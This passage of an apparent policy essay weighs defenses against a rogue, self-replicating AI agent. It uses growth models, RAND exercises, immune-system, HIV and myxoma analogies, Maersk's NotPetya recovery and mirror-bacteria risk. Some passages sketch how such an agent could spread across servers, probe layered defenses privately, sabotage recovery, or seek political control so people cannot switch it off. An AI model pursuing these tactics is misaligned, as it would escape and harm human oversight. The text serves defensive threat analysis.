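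Vermeer's pessimism applies mainly to a defense that one country improvises. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data center, and he concludes that countries that had planned together beforehand would have more options. That supports Drexler's case for starting early, but Vermeer also concludes that preventing such a crisis matters most, because nobody has a dependable way to end one.

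### How copying erodes a lead

Missiles cost money to build, but an agent that takes over a server gets another copy of itself almost for free. The server's owner has to find the copy, rebuild the machine and replace its passwords. Clearing machines one at a time is therefore likely to give the defender a terrible cost-exchange ratio.

Suppose the defenders start with 1,000 times as much computing power as the agent, and the agent doubles its capacity every week. If the defenders' capacity stays the same, the agent catches up in about ten weeks. Starting with 10,000 times as much gives them only a little over three more weeks. If they instead remove 30 percent of the agent's capacity after each doubling, that capacity grows by 40 percent a week and the agent needs about twenty weeks to catch up. Removing more than half each week makes the agent's capacity shrink, whatever the original lead.

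Real growth would slow as the agent ran short of vulnerable machines. Identical copies may also share a weakness, so a method that detects one could detect them all, a common-cause failure for the attacker. But the agent could rent servers with money it had earned or stolen, and the company renting them out might take it for an ordinary customer.

Defenders also have to know what they are fighting. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which people playing the president's senior advisers had to respond to a global cyberattack, and identifying the attacker emerged as a key need. It took them about a week of game time to learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. An agent that doubled its number of machines every week would have twice as many by then.

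A second RAND paper is more hopeful. According to the forum post *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, the paper argues that practical safeguards could protect critical US infrastructure even from a superintelligent attacker. Such safeguards slow every copy of the agent at once. If they cut the agent's weekly growth from 100 percent to 40 percent, removing 30 percent of its capacity each week would be just enough to shrink it.

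## Immune systems and the pathogens that evolve against them

A rogue agent that copied itself from server to server would spread somewhat like an infection. Vertebrates have fought infections with adaptive immune systems for roughly 500 million years, and most of the cells involved have a job as narrow as a malware scanner's.

### Defenders made at random

The body defends itself against pathogens (disease-causing organisms and viruses) without a list of the ones it will meet. It relies on an enormous number of white blood cells called lymphocytes. Each one carries many copies of a single receptor, a protein that binds to molecules of a particular shape.

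A young lymphocyte builds its receptor gene by joining DNA segments at random. Picking one of 40 segments of one kind, 25 of another and 6 of a third would give 6,000 possible combinations. Enzymes also add and remove DNA letters where the segments meet, and a complete receptor combines two chains that the cell assembles separately. There are therefore far more possible receptors than lymphocytes in one person.

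Some of these random receptors bind to the body's own molecules. The two main kinds of lymphocyte are T cells and B cells. T cells mature in the thymus, an organ behind the breastbone, and most of those that bind strongly to the body's own molecules die there. B cells go through a similar test in the bone marrow.

Most of the survivors never meet a molecule that fits their receptor. One that does can start to divide, and at two divisions a day it would have about 16,000 descendants within a week. B cells also mutate their receptor genes as they divide. Those whose receptors bind more tightly multiply more, so the antibodies they release into the blood improve over the following weeks. After the infection, some descendants remain for years as memory cells, so the body responds faster if the same pathogen returns.

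Each immune cell does one narrow task, and a mature T cell's receptor never changes. Adaptation happens in the population of cells. A scanner that its makers retrain every night adapts similarly, but its makers need an example of an attack first, while the body has usually made a few matching cells before the pathogen arrives. In effect, the thymus and bone marrow specify what to leave alone instead of what to attack. The immune system can therefore respond to many threats that were not specified in advance, but only those that some receptor can bind. Mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, might largely evade it. The response also takes days to build up, and some infections kill sooner.

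### One drug or three

HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, mutates so quickly that neither the immune system nor a single drug can usually control it for long. Since the late 1990s, doctors have usually treated it with three drugs at once, because a virus is much less likely to have the mutations needed to resist all three than to resist any one of them.

*Modeling the within-host dynamics of HIV infection* (Perelson and Ribeiro, 2013) gives an error rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁵ per letter each time HIV copies its genome. About two-thirds of the errors replace one letter with another. In an untreated patient, the virus infects about 10⁸ cells a day.

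Assume that resistance to a drug requires one particular replacement. Each letter has three possible replacements, so if they are equally likely, the chance of the right one is:

μ = (2/3 × 3 × 10⁻⁵) / 3 ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁶

The expected number of cells per day in which the virus acquires n particular replacements at once is 10⁸ × μⁿ.

| Replacements needed | Cells per day | Average wait for one |
|---|---|---|
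| 1 | About 670 | About 2 minutes |
| 2 | About 0.004 | About 7 months |
| 3 | About 0.00000003 | About 90,000 years |

Whichever drug a patient is given, some of their HIV was therefore probably resistant to it before treatment began. *Dynamics of HIV-1 Quasispecies during Antiviral Treatment Dissected Using Ultra-Deep Pyrosequencing* reports one particular resistance mutation in four of five patients before treatment. When patients take the drug lamivudine alone, resistant strains appear within a few weeks, according to *Computational Study to Determine When to Initiate and Alternate Therapy*.

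The last row overstates the safety of three drugs, because the virus can also accumulate the mutations one at a time before treatment. *Standing Genetic Variation and the Evolution of Drug Resistance in HIV* (Pennings, 2012) assumes that a resistant mutant reproduces about 5 percent less well than ordinary virus when there is no drug. With that disadvantage, each new mutant starts a line that averages about 20 infections before it dies out. If the virus accumulates all three mutations one at a time, triple mutants appear 20³, or 8,000, times as often, which is about once every 12 years. Most of these would die out by chance. Once treatment starts, the virus infects far fewer cells and has fewer chances to mutate.

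Multiplying the three probabilities is valid only if the drugs fail independently. Doctors can choose drugs so that no single mutation gives resistance to two of them. Keeping all three active throughout the body at all times is harder. Some drugs reach certain tissues poorly, and some leave the blood sooner than others when a patient misses a dose, so some of the virus may face only one drug and become resistant to it. *Understanding patterns of HIV multi-drug resistance* models both possibilities and finds that uneven reach across tissues could explain why resistance still appears after years of treatment, while missed doses could not. It also notes that neither model fits all the data. Two strains that each resist one drug can also exchange genetic material and produce a strain that resists both. A patient who runs out of all three drugs loses every layer at once, which is a common-cause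 failure. The virus then returns to its original level in about four weeks, and new resistant mutants arise as it grows.

Patient records suggest that the drugs often fail one after another. Pennings cites a British study of 4,306 patients who started three-drug treatment between 1996 and 2003. After two years, 13 percent had resistant virus. The virus resisted one class of drug in 7 percent of patients and more than one class in 6 percent, including three classes in 1 percent. Pennings infers that a single mutation can let the virus grow even though the other two drugs still work against it. On this view, the virus doesn't need three mutations at once, and the combination helps mainly by keeping the virus population small. Pennings limits this conclusion to the drug combinations in the study and expects different results for others.

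### Stronger attacks and faster escape

The immune system's own attacks also select for resistant virus. In a model that Perelson and Ribeiro describe, ordinary virus multiplies at rate r, and T cells kill the cells it infects at rate k. An escape mutant avoids the killing but multiplies only at rate r(1 − c), where c is the cost of the mutation to the virus. Ignoring new mutations, the ratio of mutant to ordinary virus grows at the rate:

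r(1 − c) − (r − k) = k − cr

With r at 1 per day, k at 0.3 and c at 0.1, the ratio rises by about 22 percent a day. If the mutation cuts the virus's growth by 30 percent instead of 10, the mutant has no advantage. Attacking harder therefore speeds up the escape when the virus can change the targeted feature with little loss of growth, and a defense lasts longer if it targets something the virus can't change without growing much more slowly. A malware scanner that matches a line of text in a file is similarly weak because a programmer can change the text without affecting how the malware works.

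### Myxoma virus and Australian rabbits

By the time biologists study a host and its parasite, both have usually been evolving for a long time. The evolution of rabbits and myxoma virus in Australia is easier to measure because laboratories kept the original virus and could test it on rabbits whose ancestors had never been exposed to it.

Myxoma virus causes a mild skin tumor in its natural host, a South American rabbit, but a deadly disease in European rabbits. Australian scientists released it in 1950 to control European rabbits. The original strain killed 99.8 percent of the laboratory rabbits it infected, but strains that killed somewhat less often soon replaced it. Mosquitoes spread the virus by picking it up from infected skin, and they have more time to do so when a rabbit lives longer. But the mildest strains spread poorly because rabbits cleared them quickly. From 1951 to 1980, most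 strains still killed between 60 and 95 percent of laboratory rabbits.

The rabbits also became more resistant. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* (Kerr, Liu and colleagues, 2015) reviews tests on wild rabbits from Lake Urana in New South Wales. Researchers infected rabbits from each generation with the same strain, and the share that died fell from 90 to 26 percent over seven annual outbreaks.

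The virus did not remain moderately virulent. According to *Next step in the ongoing arms race* (2017), most strains collected in the 1990s, unlike those from the 1950s, caused a lethal immune collapse similar to septic shock in laboratory rabbits with no resistance. Bacteria often spread through the rabbits' organs without causing visible inflammation.

In *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia*, Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues (2022) tested later strains on two lines of laboratory rabbits, one of which turned out to have some resistance. The table shows four of the eight strains they compared directly. Deaths include rabbits that the researchers put down.

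| Strain | Susceptible rabbits: deaths, average survival | Partly resistant rabbits: deaths, average survival |
|---|---|---|
| Lausanne, 1949 | 6 of 6, 12.5 days | 6 of 6, 13.2 days |
| ABC Range, 2014 | 6 of 6, 9.1 days | 6 of 6, 11.4 days |
| Coomandook, 2013 | 6 of 6, 16.3 days | 5 of 6, 24 days |
| Wonga Park, 2012 | 5 of 6, 23 days | 0 of 6 |

These groups are small, and rabbits of the same line infected with one strain not in the table survived an average of 19.1 days in one trial and 11.8 in another. But the strains clearly did not all become deadlier. Kerr and colleagues propose that selection favored virus that suppresses inflammation in the skin, because it then stays there longer at high concentrations for insects to pick up. In their view, the immune collapse would be a side effect in some strains.

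In *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights*, Cooke, Taggart and Patel (2023) dispute that the contest was strictly an arms race. They combined 45 years of tests and found that resistance rose quickly for about 10 years, leveled off for another 10 to 15, and rose again after Australians introduced rabbit fleas, which also carry the virus. They suggest that during the plateau many rabbits survived the disease and then starved on overgrazed land before they could breed. A defender's rate of improvement can therefore depend on conditions largely unrelated to how either side attacks or defends.

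### Parasites from the bottom of a pond

The water flea *Daphnia magna* lays dormant eggs that sink into the mud, where spores of its parasites also survive. For *Host–parasite ‘Red Queen’ dynamics archived in pond sediment*, Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues (2007) sliced sediment from a Belgian pond into layers that each covered two to four years. They hatched the eggs and revived *Pasteuria ramosa*, a bacterium that stops *Daphnia* from reproducing. They then exposed the *Daphnia* from each layer to parasites from the same layer, the older layer below and the newer one above.

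Parasites from the same period as the *Daphnia* infected 65 percent of them on average, compared with 55 percent for older parasites and 57 percent for later ones. The parasites had apparently adapted to the *Daphnia* that were common at the time, then lost some of that ability as the *Daphnia* population changed. Biologists call this a Red Queen pattern, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. This kind of adaptation also explains why a mixed population is harder to exploit, since a parasite adapted to the most common type does worse against the rare ones.

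The evidence is only suggestive. The overall difference was borderline significant (P = 0.05); it was clearer in the experiment with three parasite samples per layer and not significant in the one with a single sample. An earlier study of another pond found no such pattern. Over the years, parasites did not get better at infecting *Daphnia* from their own period, but they did produce more spores and reduce their hosts' fertility more. Like myxoma, this parasite does not support the idea that pathogens always become milder.

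### Bacteria that store pieces of their attackers

Some bacteria have an adaptive defense called CRISPR. When a phage (a virus that infects bacteria) attacks, a bacterium can store a piece of the phage's DNA, 30 to 70 letters long, in its own genome. Its CRISPR proteins then cut up matching DNA from later attackers, and its descendants inherit the stored piece. This works much like a malware scanner that updates its own list of signatures.

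A phage can escape by mutating the part of the sequence that has to match almost exactly. But different bacteria store different pieces, so one mutation gets the phage past only some of them. *Epidemiological and evolutionary consequences of different types of CRISPR-Cas systems* reports simulations in which the phage was likely to die out when the diversity of stored pieces was above a threshold. A single bacterium can also store several pieces, so the phage has to change in several places at once, as HIV does to escape a combination of drugs. *The effect of phage genetic diversity on bacterial resistance evolution* reports that, among bacteria that acquired CRISPR immunity, most stored one piece when they faced identical phages and several when they faced varied ones.

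### What the defense costs

A defense that attacks nearly anything unfamiliar will sometimes attack the body. The thymus misses some of the T cells that bind to the body's own molecules, and these can cause autoimmune disease. A stricter test in the thymus would also remove cells that might have recognized a pathogen whose molecules resemble the body's own. CRISPR has a related problem, because the bacterium's genome contains the sequences that the CRISPR proteins cut. According to *Dynamics of adaptive immunity against phage in bacterial populations*, many CRISPR systems act only on DNA with a certain short marker beside the match, which probably helps protect the bacterium.

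*Analyzing Advanced AI Systems Against Definitions of Life and Consciousness* (2025) compares a filter that quarantines sabotaged training data to an immune system. If the filter's threshold is too strict, it catches nearly all the sabotage but also removes clean examples that the AI system needs, as in an autoimmune disorder. If the threshold is too lax, sabotage gets through, as in an immune deficiency.

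Pathogens also attack the immune system itself. HIV mainly infects CD4+ T cells, which help activate other lymphocytes, so the infection gradually disables the response against it. HIV can also lie dormant in memory T cells, where drugs that block replication don't remove it. Perelson and Ribeiro cite an estimate that this reservoir could last as long as 60 years. Myxoma virus has about 158 different genes, and at least 42 of them have a known or possible role in countering the host's defenses or determining which animals the virus can infect. Attackers who exploited flaws in Microsoft Defender similarly targeted the defense itself.

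### Attackers that can plan

Computer scientists have copied the immune system's cycle of variation and selection in algorithms for optimization and pattern recognition. *Agent-Native Immune System* (Shen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) applies the analogy to the security of AI agents and proposes a six-layer defense inside the agent, including "vaccines" that adapt to new threats. The paper compares the values an agent acquires in training to a constitution and the immune system to law enforcement. It concludes that training alone is not enough because the defense must keep adapting while the agent works.

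The history of HIV is a good argument for continual adaptation. But a defense that works inside the agent's reasoning may be attacked through that reasoning, much as HIV attacks the cells that direct the immune response. One of the proposed layers isolates the agent physically and logically, and should be harder to subvert because it doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning.

The analogy is weakest where a defense depends on the attacker's inability to plan. HIV mutates at random, and a virus that resists only one of three effective drugs gains little. An intelligent attacker could study each defense separately and combine the results, much as the thief with a timer could work out the door lock's PIN one digit at a time. An agent with copies of three defensive services could practice on each in private, so layers that would stop a pathogen for thousands of years might not delay the agent for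 long. Defenders can recover some of the advantage by keeping copies away from the agent and not revealing which layer blocked an attempt.

The parasites in the pond also lost some of their ability to infect earlier *Daphnia*, whereas a software agent can keep every method that has worked. Bringing back an old defense would help only if the agent's old methods no longer worked against it.

An agent also does not necessarily benefit from sparing its victims. The milder strains of myxoma spread because living rabbits kept the virus available to mosquitoes. An agent that needs people to run power stations has a similar reason to keep them alive, but only until machines can do the work.

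Even the successful defenses in these cases involved losses that people would not accept. Myxoma killed more than 90 percent of the rabbits in much of Australia and about 99 percent in Britain. The species survived because the remaining rabbits reproduced quickly and passed on their resistance. The rabbits at Lake Urana went through seven generations of selection in seven years, which would take humans nearly two centuries.

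## Repairable and irreparable damage: Maersk and mirror bacteria

People can recover from most disasters by rebuilding from whatever survived, as Australia's wild rabbits did after myxoma. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall its whole computer network after an attack in 2017, and did so within weeks. But some attacks are irreversible. In 2024, scientists warned that mirror bacteria, which nobody has made, could do damage that people would never be able to repair.

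### Ten days without computers

On June 27, 2017, a malicious program called NotPetya spread through Maersk's network to ports, offices and ships in more than 120 countries. It encrypted computers and demanded a ransom, but CIO Dive, a trade publication, classifies it as a wiper, a program that destroys data. Like the malicious program at eScan, it spread through a compromised software update. iTnews' *Maersk had to reinstall all IT systems after NotPetya infection* reports a suspicion that its makers meant to damage computer systems in Ukraine, so Maersk was probably not their target.

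Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said in early 2018 that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days. That is about 4,900 machines a day. Snabe would have expected the job to take at least six months. Employees coordinated operations by hand in the meantime, according to SecurityWeek, and Snabe said volume fell by only 20 percent.

Deloitte, which helped with the repairs, reports in *Delivering sustainable transformation in the wake of A.P. Moller Maersk’s global cyber attack* that more than 60,000 PCs were infected and that rebuilding took five weeks. Snabe may have counted only what Maersk needed to resume business, while Deloitte counted everything. Maersk expected to lose between $200 million and $300 million, according to Security Affairs' *Maersk chair revealed its company reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 Servers*. ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt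 hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack* later put the cost at $250 million or more.

Maersk's recovery from NotPetya depended partly on a single server. Large office networks usually have several domain controllers, which check who is logging in and what each account may use. They copy one another's data, so losing one does little harm, but NotPetya could disable many at once, a common-cause failure. Business Knowledge's newsletter *Maersk’s NotPetya Meltdown* says that Maersk found an uninfected domain controller in Ghana and used it to help restore accounts and permissions. A company can avoid depending on such luck by keeping a copy of this data disconnected from its network.

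Maersk also had help from organizations that were still operating. More than 130 people from Deloitte joined the rebuilding, and suppliers could deliver computers and software. The attack also ended, since NotPetya spread automatically and nobody is known to have attacked the machines again after Maersk repaired them.

An agent that wanted to keep Maersk out of business would have attacked again. Suppose technicians restore 4,900 machines a day, and each day the agent wrecks 20 percent of the working machines. The number of working machines levels off at 24,500, half the network, because the agent then wrecks as many each day as the technicians restore. The agent might also look for the surviving copy in Ghana or attack the suppliers. Maersk's recovery is therefore good evidence that a company can survive the loss of nearly all its computers, but weak evidence that it could do so while the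 attacker was still active.

### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can take two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because all the molecules would have to reverse at once. Scientists might eventually build one.

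*No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes a 2019 meeting where about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists suggested ideas for the US National Science Foundation to fund. Creating mirror bacteria was among their favorites. One participant, John Glass, recalls that nobody there specialized in immunology or infectious disease. Chemists at Purdue University had pointed out as early as 1992 that ordinary life would have no defense against such organisms. But the chemists who made mirror molecules and the biologists who worked on artificial cells knew little of each other's progress, and neither group was responsible for asking how an immune system would respond to mirror bacteria.

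In December 2024, Glass and 37 other scientists, most of whom had started out skeptical, published a warning in *Science* titled *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). They argue that mirror bacteria might multiply unchecked in the body. Bacteria regularly get in through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system normally clears them, but much of that response depends on receptors and enzymes that would fit mirror molecules as badly as a left-hand glove fits a right hand. Mirror bacteria also might not need the adaptations that ordinary pathogens use to invade a particular host, so they could threaten people, animals and plants together.

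Outside the body, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to eat them. Mirror bacteria would have less usable food but also fewer enemies, so they might spread and diversify like an invasive species. People could develop drugs and resistant crops but could not deliver them to every forest, river and ocean. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) also concludes that protecting all the affected species would probably be impossible.

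None of the conditions that helped Maersk would apply to mirror bacteria. There is no second biosphere that could send help or be used to restore this one, and the bacteria would not stop reproducing after ten days.

Adamala and colleagues do not predict the worst case, but they cannot rule it out. They add that even a less widespread organism could do irreversible harm. Safeguards built into mirror bacteria might fail through evolution or human error, and someone else could make a version without them. They therefore recommend that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence shows that the danger is not extraordinary. They estimate that the ability to create them is at least a decade away.

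### How strong is the evidence?

Andy Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas, doubts that mirror organisms will exist soon or would do much harm. He puts them at "position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, says mirror organisms are far beyond present science and opposes a broad halt to early research that might lead to medicines. Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that some researchers think it unwise to call for moratoriums before anyone has shown that mirror life is feasible or dangerous.

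Others question the biology. An article from the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reports chemist David Perrin's view that the warning said too little about how the immune system might respond and about the many existing drugs. Some sugars on cell surfaces already occur in both left- and right-handed forms, and immune systems can recognize both.

There is also direct evidence that the immune system could mount some response to mirror bacteria. Some ordinary bacteria have right-handed amino acids in their outer coating, and *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* describes a vaccine based on one such coating that produced antibodies. But according to the same article, immune cells probably could not cut up mirror proteins to display the pieces to T cells, a step that stronger antibody responses require. According to *Microbial Primer*, antibodies could in principle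 bind to mirror bacteria, but it is unclear what would trigger the antibody response.

Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, had assumed that a body able to make antibodies against any shape could handle mirror bacteria. He changed his mind after considering the earlier step, in which other cells have to detect an invader, and concluding that this step might fail.

The dispute over ecology is newer. *Ecological constraints to mirror life* (Pla-Mauri, Maull and colleagues, 2026) models competition for resources between mirror and natural organisms. According to Chemistry World's *Would mirror life really threaten our own?*, the modeling suggests that natural cells would outcompete mirror cells in the wild. Five signatories of the *Science* warning and a sixth researcher responded in July in *Comment on “Ecological constraints to mirror life”* (Agashe, Binder and colleagues,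 2026). If the model is right, it weakens the case for worldwide spread. It would not rule out deadly infections, because a bacterium outcompeted in a pond might still grow in an animal whose immune system does not respond to it.

Researchers can test parts of the argument without releasing a mirror bacterium, by using mirror molecules, which do not reproduce. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that computer simulations suggest few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, but that the evidence on immune evasion is less certain. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, wants laboratories to check immune recognition next.

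### What governments and funders have done

Several funders, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, have said they will not pay for research aimed at creating mirror organisms. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. In March 2026, the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international rules well before mirror life becomes possible, but neither body can compel a government to act.

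The United States went further in July. United States Government (2026), a policy on high-risk biology, prohibits federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. Institutions that receive federal money for life sciences must also report dangerous research that others pay for. But according to the policy, stopping all such research in the country would take further legislation.

Eleven days later, in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) wrote that governments had not yet set out policy responses. The funding ban is an exception, but it falls well short of what another RAND team recommends. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) say the United States should seek joint restraint with other scientific powers, especially China, and renounce mirror life even if it suspects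 others of pursuing it. They warn that secrecy or a pact among allies alone could start a race to create mirror life.

### A failure once in a hundred years

Suppose a defense has a 1 percent chance of failing each year. If each failure costs $300 million, roughly Maersk's loss, the average cost is $3 million a year. A large company can insure against that or save for it. If a failure is irreversible, the defense has to hold every year, and the chance that it holds for a century is:

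0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

| Chance of failure per year | Average repair bill per century, if recoverable | Chance of no failure in a century |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3 billion | 0.003% |
| 1% | $300 million | 37% |
| 0.1% | $30 million | 90% |
| 0.01% | $3 million | 99% |

The chance of a failure is the same in both cases, but the defender can try again only if the damage is recoverable. Faster repairs also help in that case, and halving the cost of each repair saves as much as halving the number of failures. If the damage is irreversible, only preventing failures helps. Cutting the annual chance of a failure from 1 to 0.5 percent raises the chance of getting through a century without one from 37 to 61 percent.

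The risks from different domains also add up. If ten domains each have a 0.1 percent annual chance of irreversible failure, and the chances are independent, the chance of getting through a century without one is again about 37 percent. A defender who looked at each domain separately would see a 90 percent chance of success in each.

These figures assume the risk never changes. If it starts at 1 percent and falls by a twentieth each year, the chance of never failing is about 82 percent. But defenders usually improve by studying attacks that succeeded. KataGo's developer needed games the program had lost, and Anthropic rebuilt its filters after testers got past them. When damage is irreversible, defenders have to learn from tests, near misses and smaller failures, which may not resemble the attack that matters.

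### Sorting the damage

Most domains contain both kinds of damage. The table gives a rough sorting.

| Domain | What people can usually restore | What could make the damage permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Data theft | Passwords and keys, by replacing them | Nobody can make a stolen secret secret again, and it may help someone build a weapon |
| Power grids | Electricity, often within hours or days | The outage lasts until food, water and fuel run out |
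| Financial systems | Account records, from backups | Someone has altered the records for so long that no backup is reliable |
| Pandemics | Population and ordinary life, though not the dead | Too few people survive to keep a modern society running |
| Nuclear command | Normal operations, if someone catches a false alarm in time | A government launches missiles that it can't recall |
| Political control | Accountable government, through courts, elections or revolt | The rulers control the weapons and no longer need anyone's work or consent |

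Damage to nuclear command can go from repairable to irreparable in minutes. Damage to power grids and financial systems would take longer to become irreparable, and whether it does often depends on its scale. Suppose a country has ten spare high-voltage transformers and its suppliers can deliver five more each month. Engineers can use the spares to replace ten destroyed transformers, but if an attacker destroys 100 by the same method, the last replacement arrives after 18 months. By then, some of the people who would install it may have had to leave.

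Data theft is the easiest to misjudge, because the permanent harm may occur outside the breached systems. The theft at Hugging Face did little lasting harm, but the theft of a weapon design might look similar in a security log, since in both cases an intruder copied files.

### Where to spend the effort

Kalra and colleagues rank preventing mirror life well above building resilience to it. They argue that action must come before the first mirror organism exists, because containment and defense may become impossible once it does, and they treat countermeasures as a limited fallback. Adamala and colleagues also see some value in research on detection and local protection in case prevention fails. Even detection is an open problem. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) lists technical questions from a workshop, including which tools could reveal a mirror organism's presence.

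More of the budget should go to resilience where damage is recoverable at first. Spare transformers, disconnected backups and food stores can keep a blackout from becoming a collapse, even though they don't stop an attack.

Critics of a defended world have a strong objection to such planning. They argue that an agent that can choose its domain will choose one where defenders can't recover from the first attack, since repairable damage only warns them and gives them practice. They consider the Maersk and Hugging Face attacks poor guides because neither attacker was trying to permanently harm its victim.

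The reply is right that average failure rates mean little against an attacker who chooses where to strike. But an agent that still needs human workers has a reason to avoid outcomes that would kill them. Lasting political control would suit it much better, because it would keep its workers and they could no longer switch it off. Physical safeguards also help less with political control than with any other domain in the table, since an agent might gain it by persuasion, bribery or lawful appointment.

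A biological attack would require more from the outside world, including laboratories, materials and, unless the agent had robots, people to do the work. A funding ban doesn't stop anyone who isn't seeking funding, but suppliers can screen orders, as The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* recommends for synthetic DNA and RNA. Screening is a narrow task that a bounded service could do. Adamala and colleagues want anyone who tries to make mirror bacteria to face several difficult, expensive and slow steps, and each step would give defenders a chance to notice the attempt.

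Defenders can also accept some stolen data and some blackouts so that they can concentrate on the few places where damage would be irreparable. They can't ignore the rest, because an agent may reach a guarded laboratory through a stolen password. Even a break-in that is easy to repair may be a warning of a worse attack, so defenders need to find out what the intruder wanted before they close the investigation.

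Prevention can itself do permanent harm. Byrnes worried that extreme measures against dangerous AI might end in disaster, and a surveillance system strict enough to stop every secret laboratory could also help a government stay in power permanently. A ban on creating mirror bacteria carries much less of that risk. If experiments show that the immune system can handle them, governments can lift the ban, and the harm will have been some years of delayed research.
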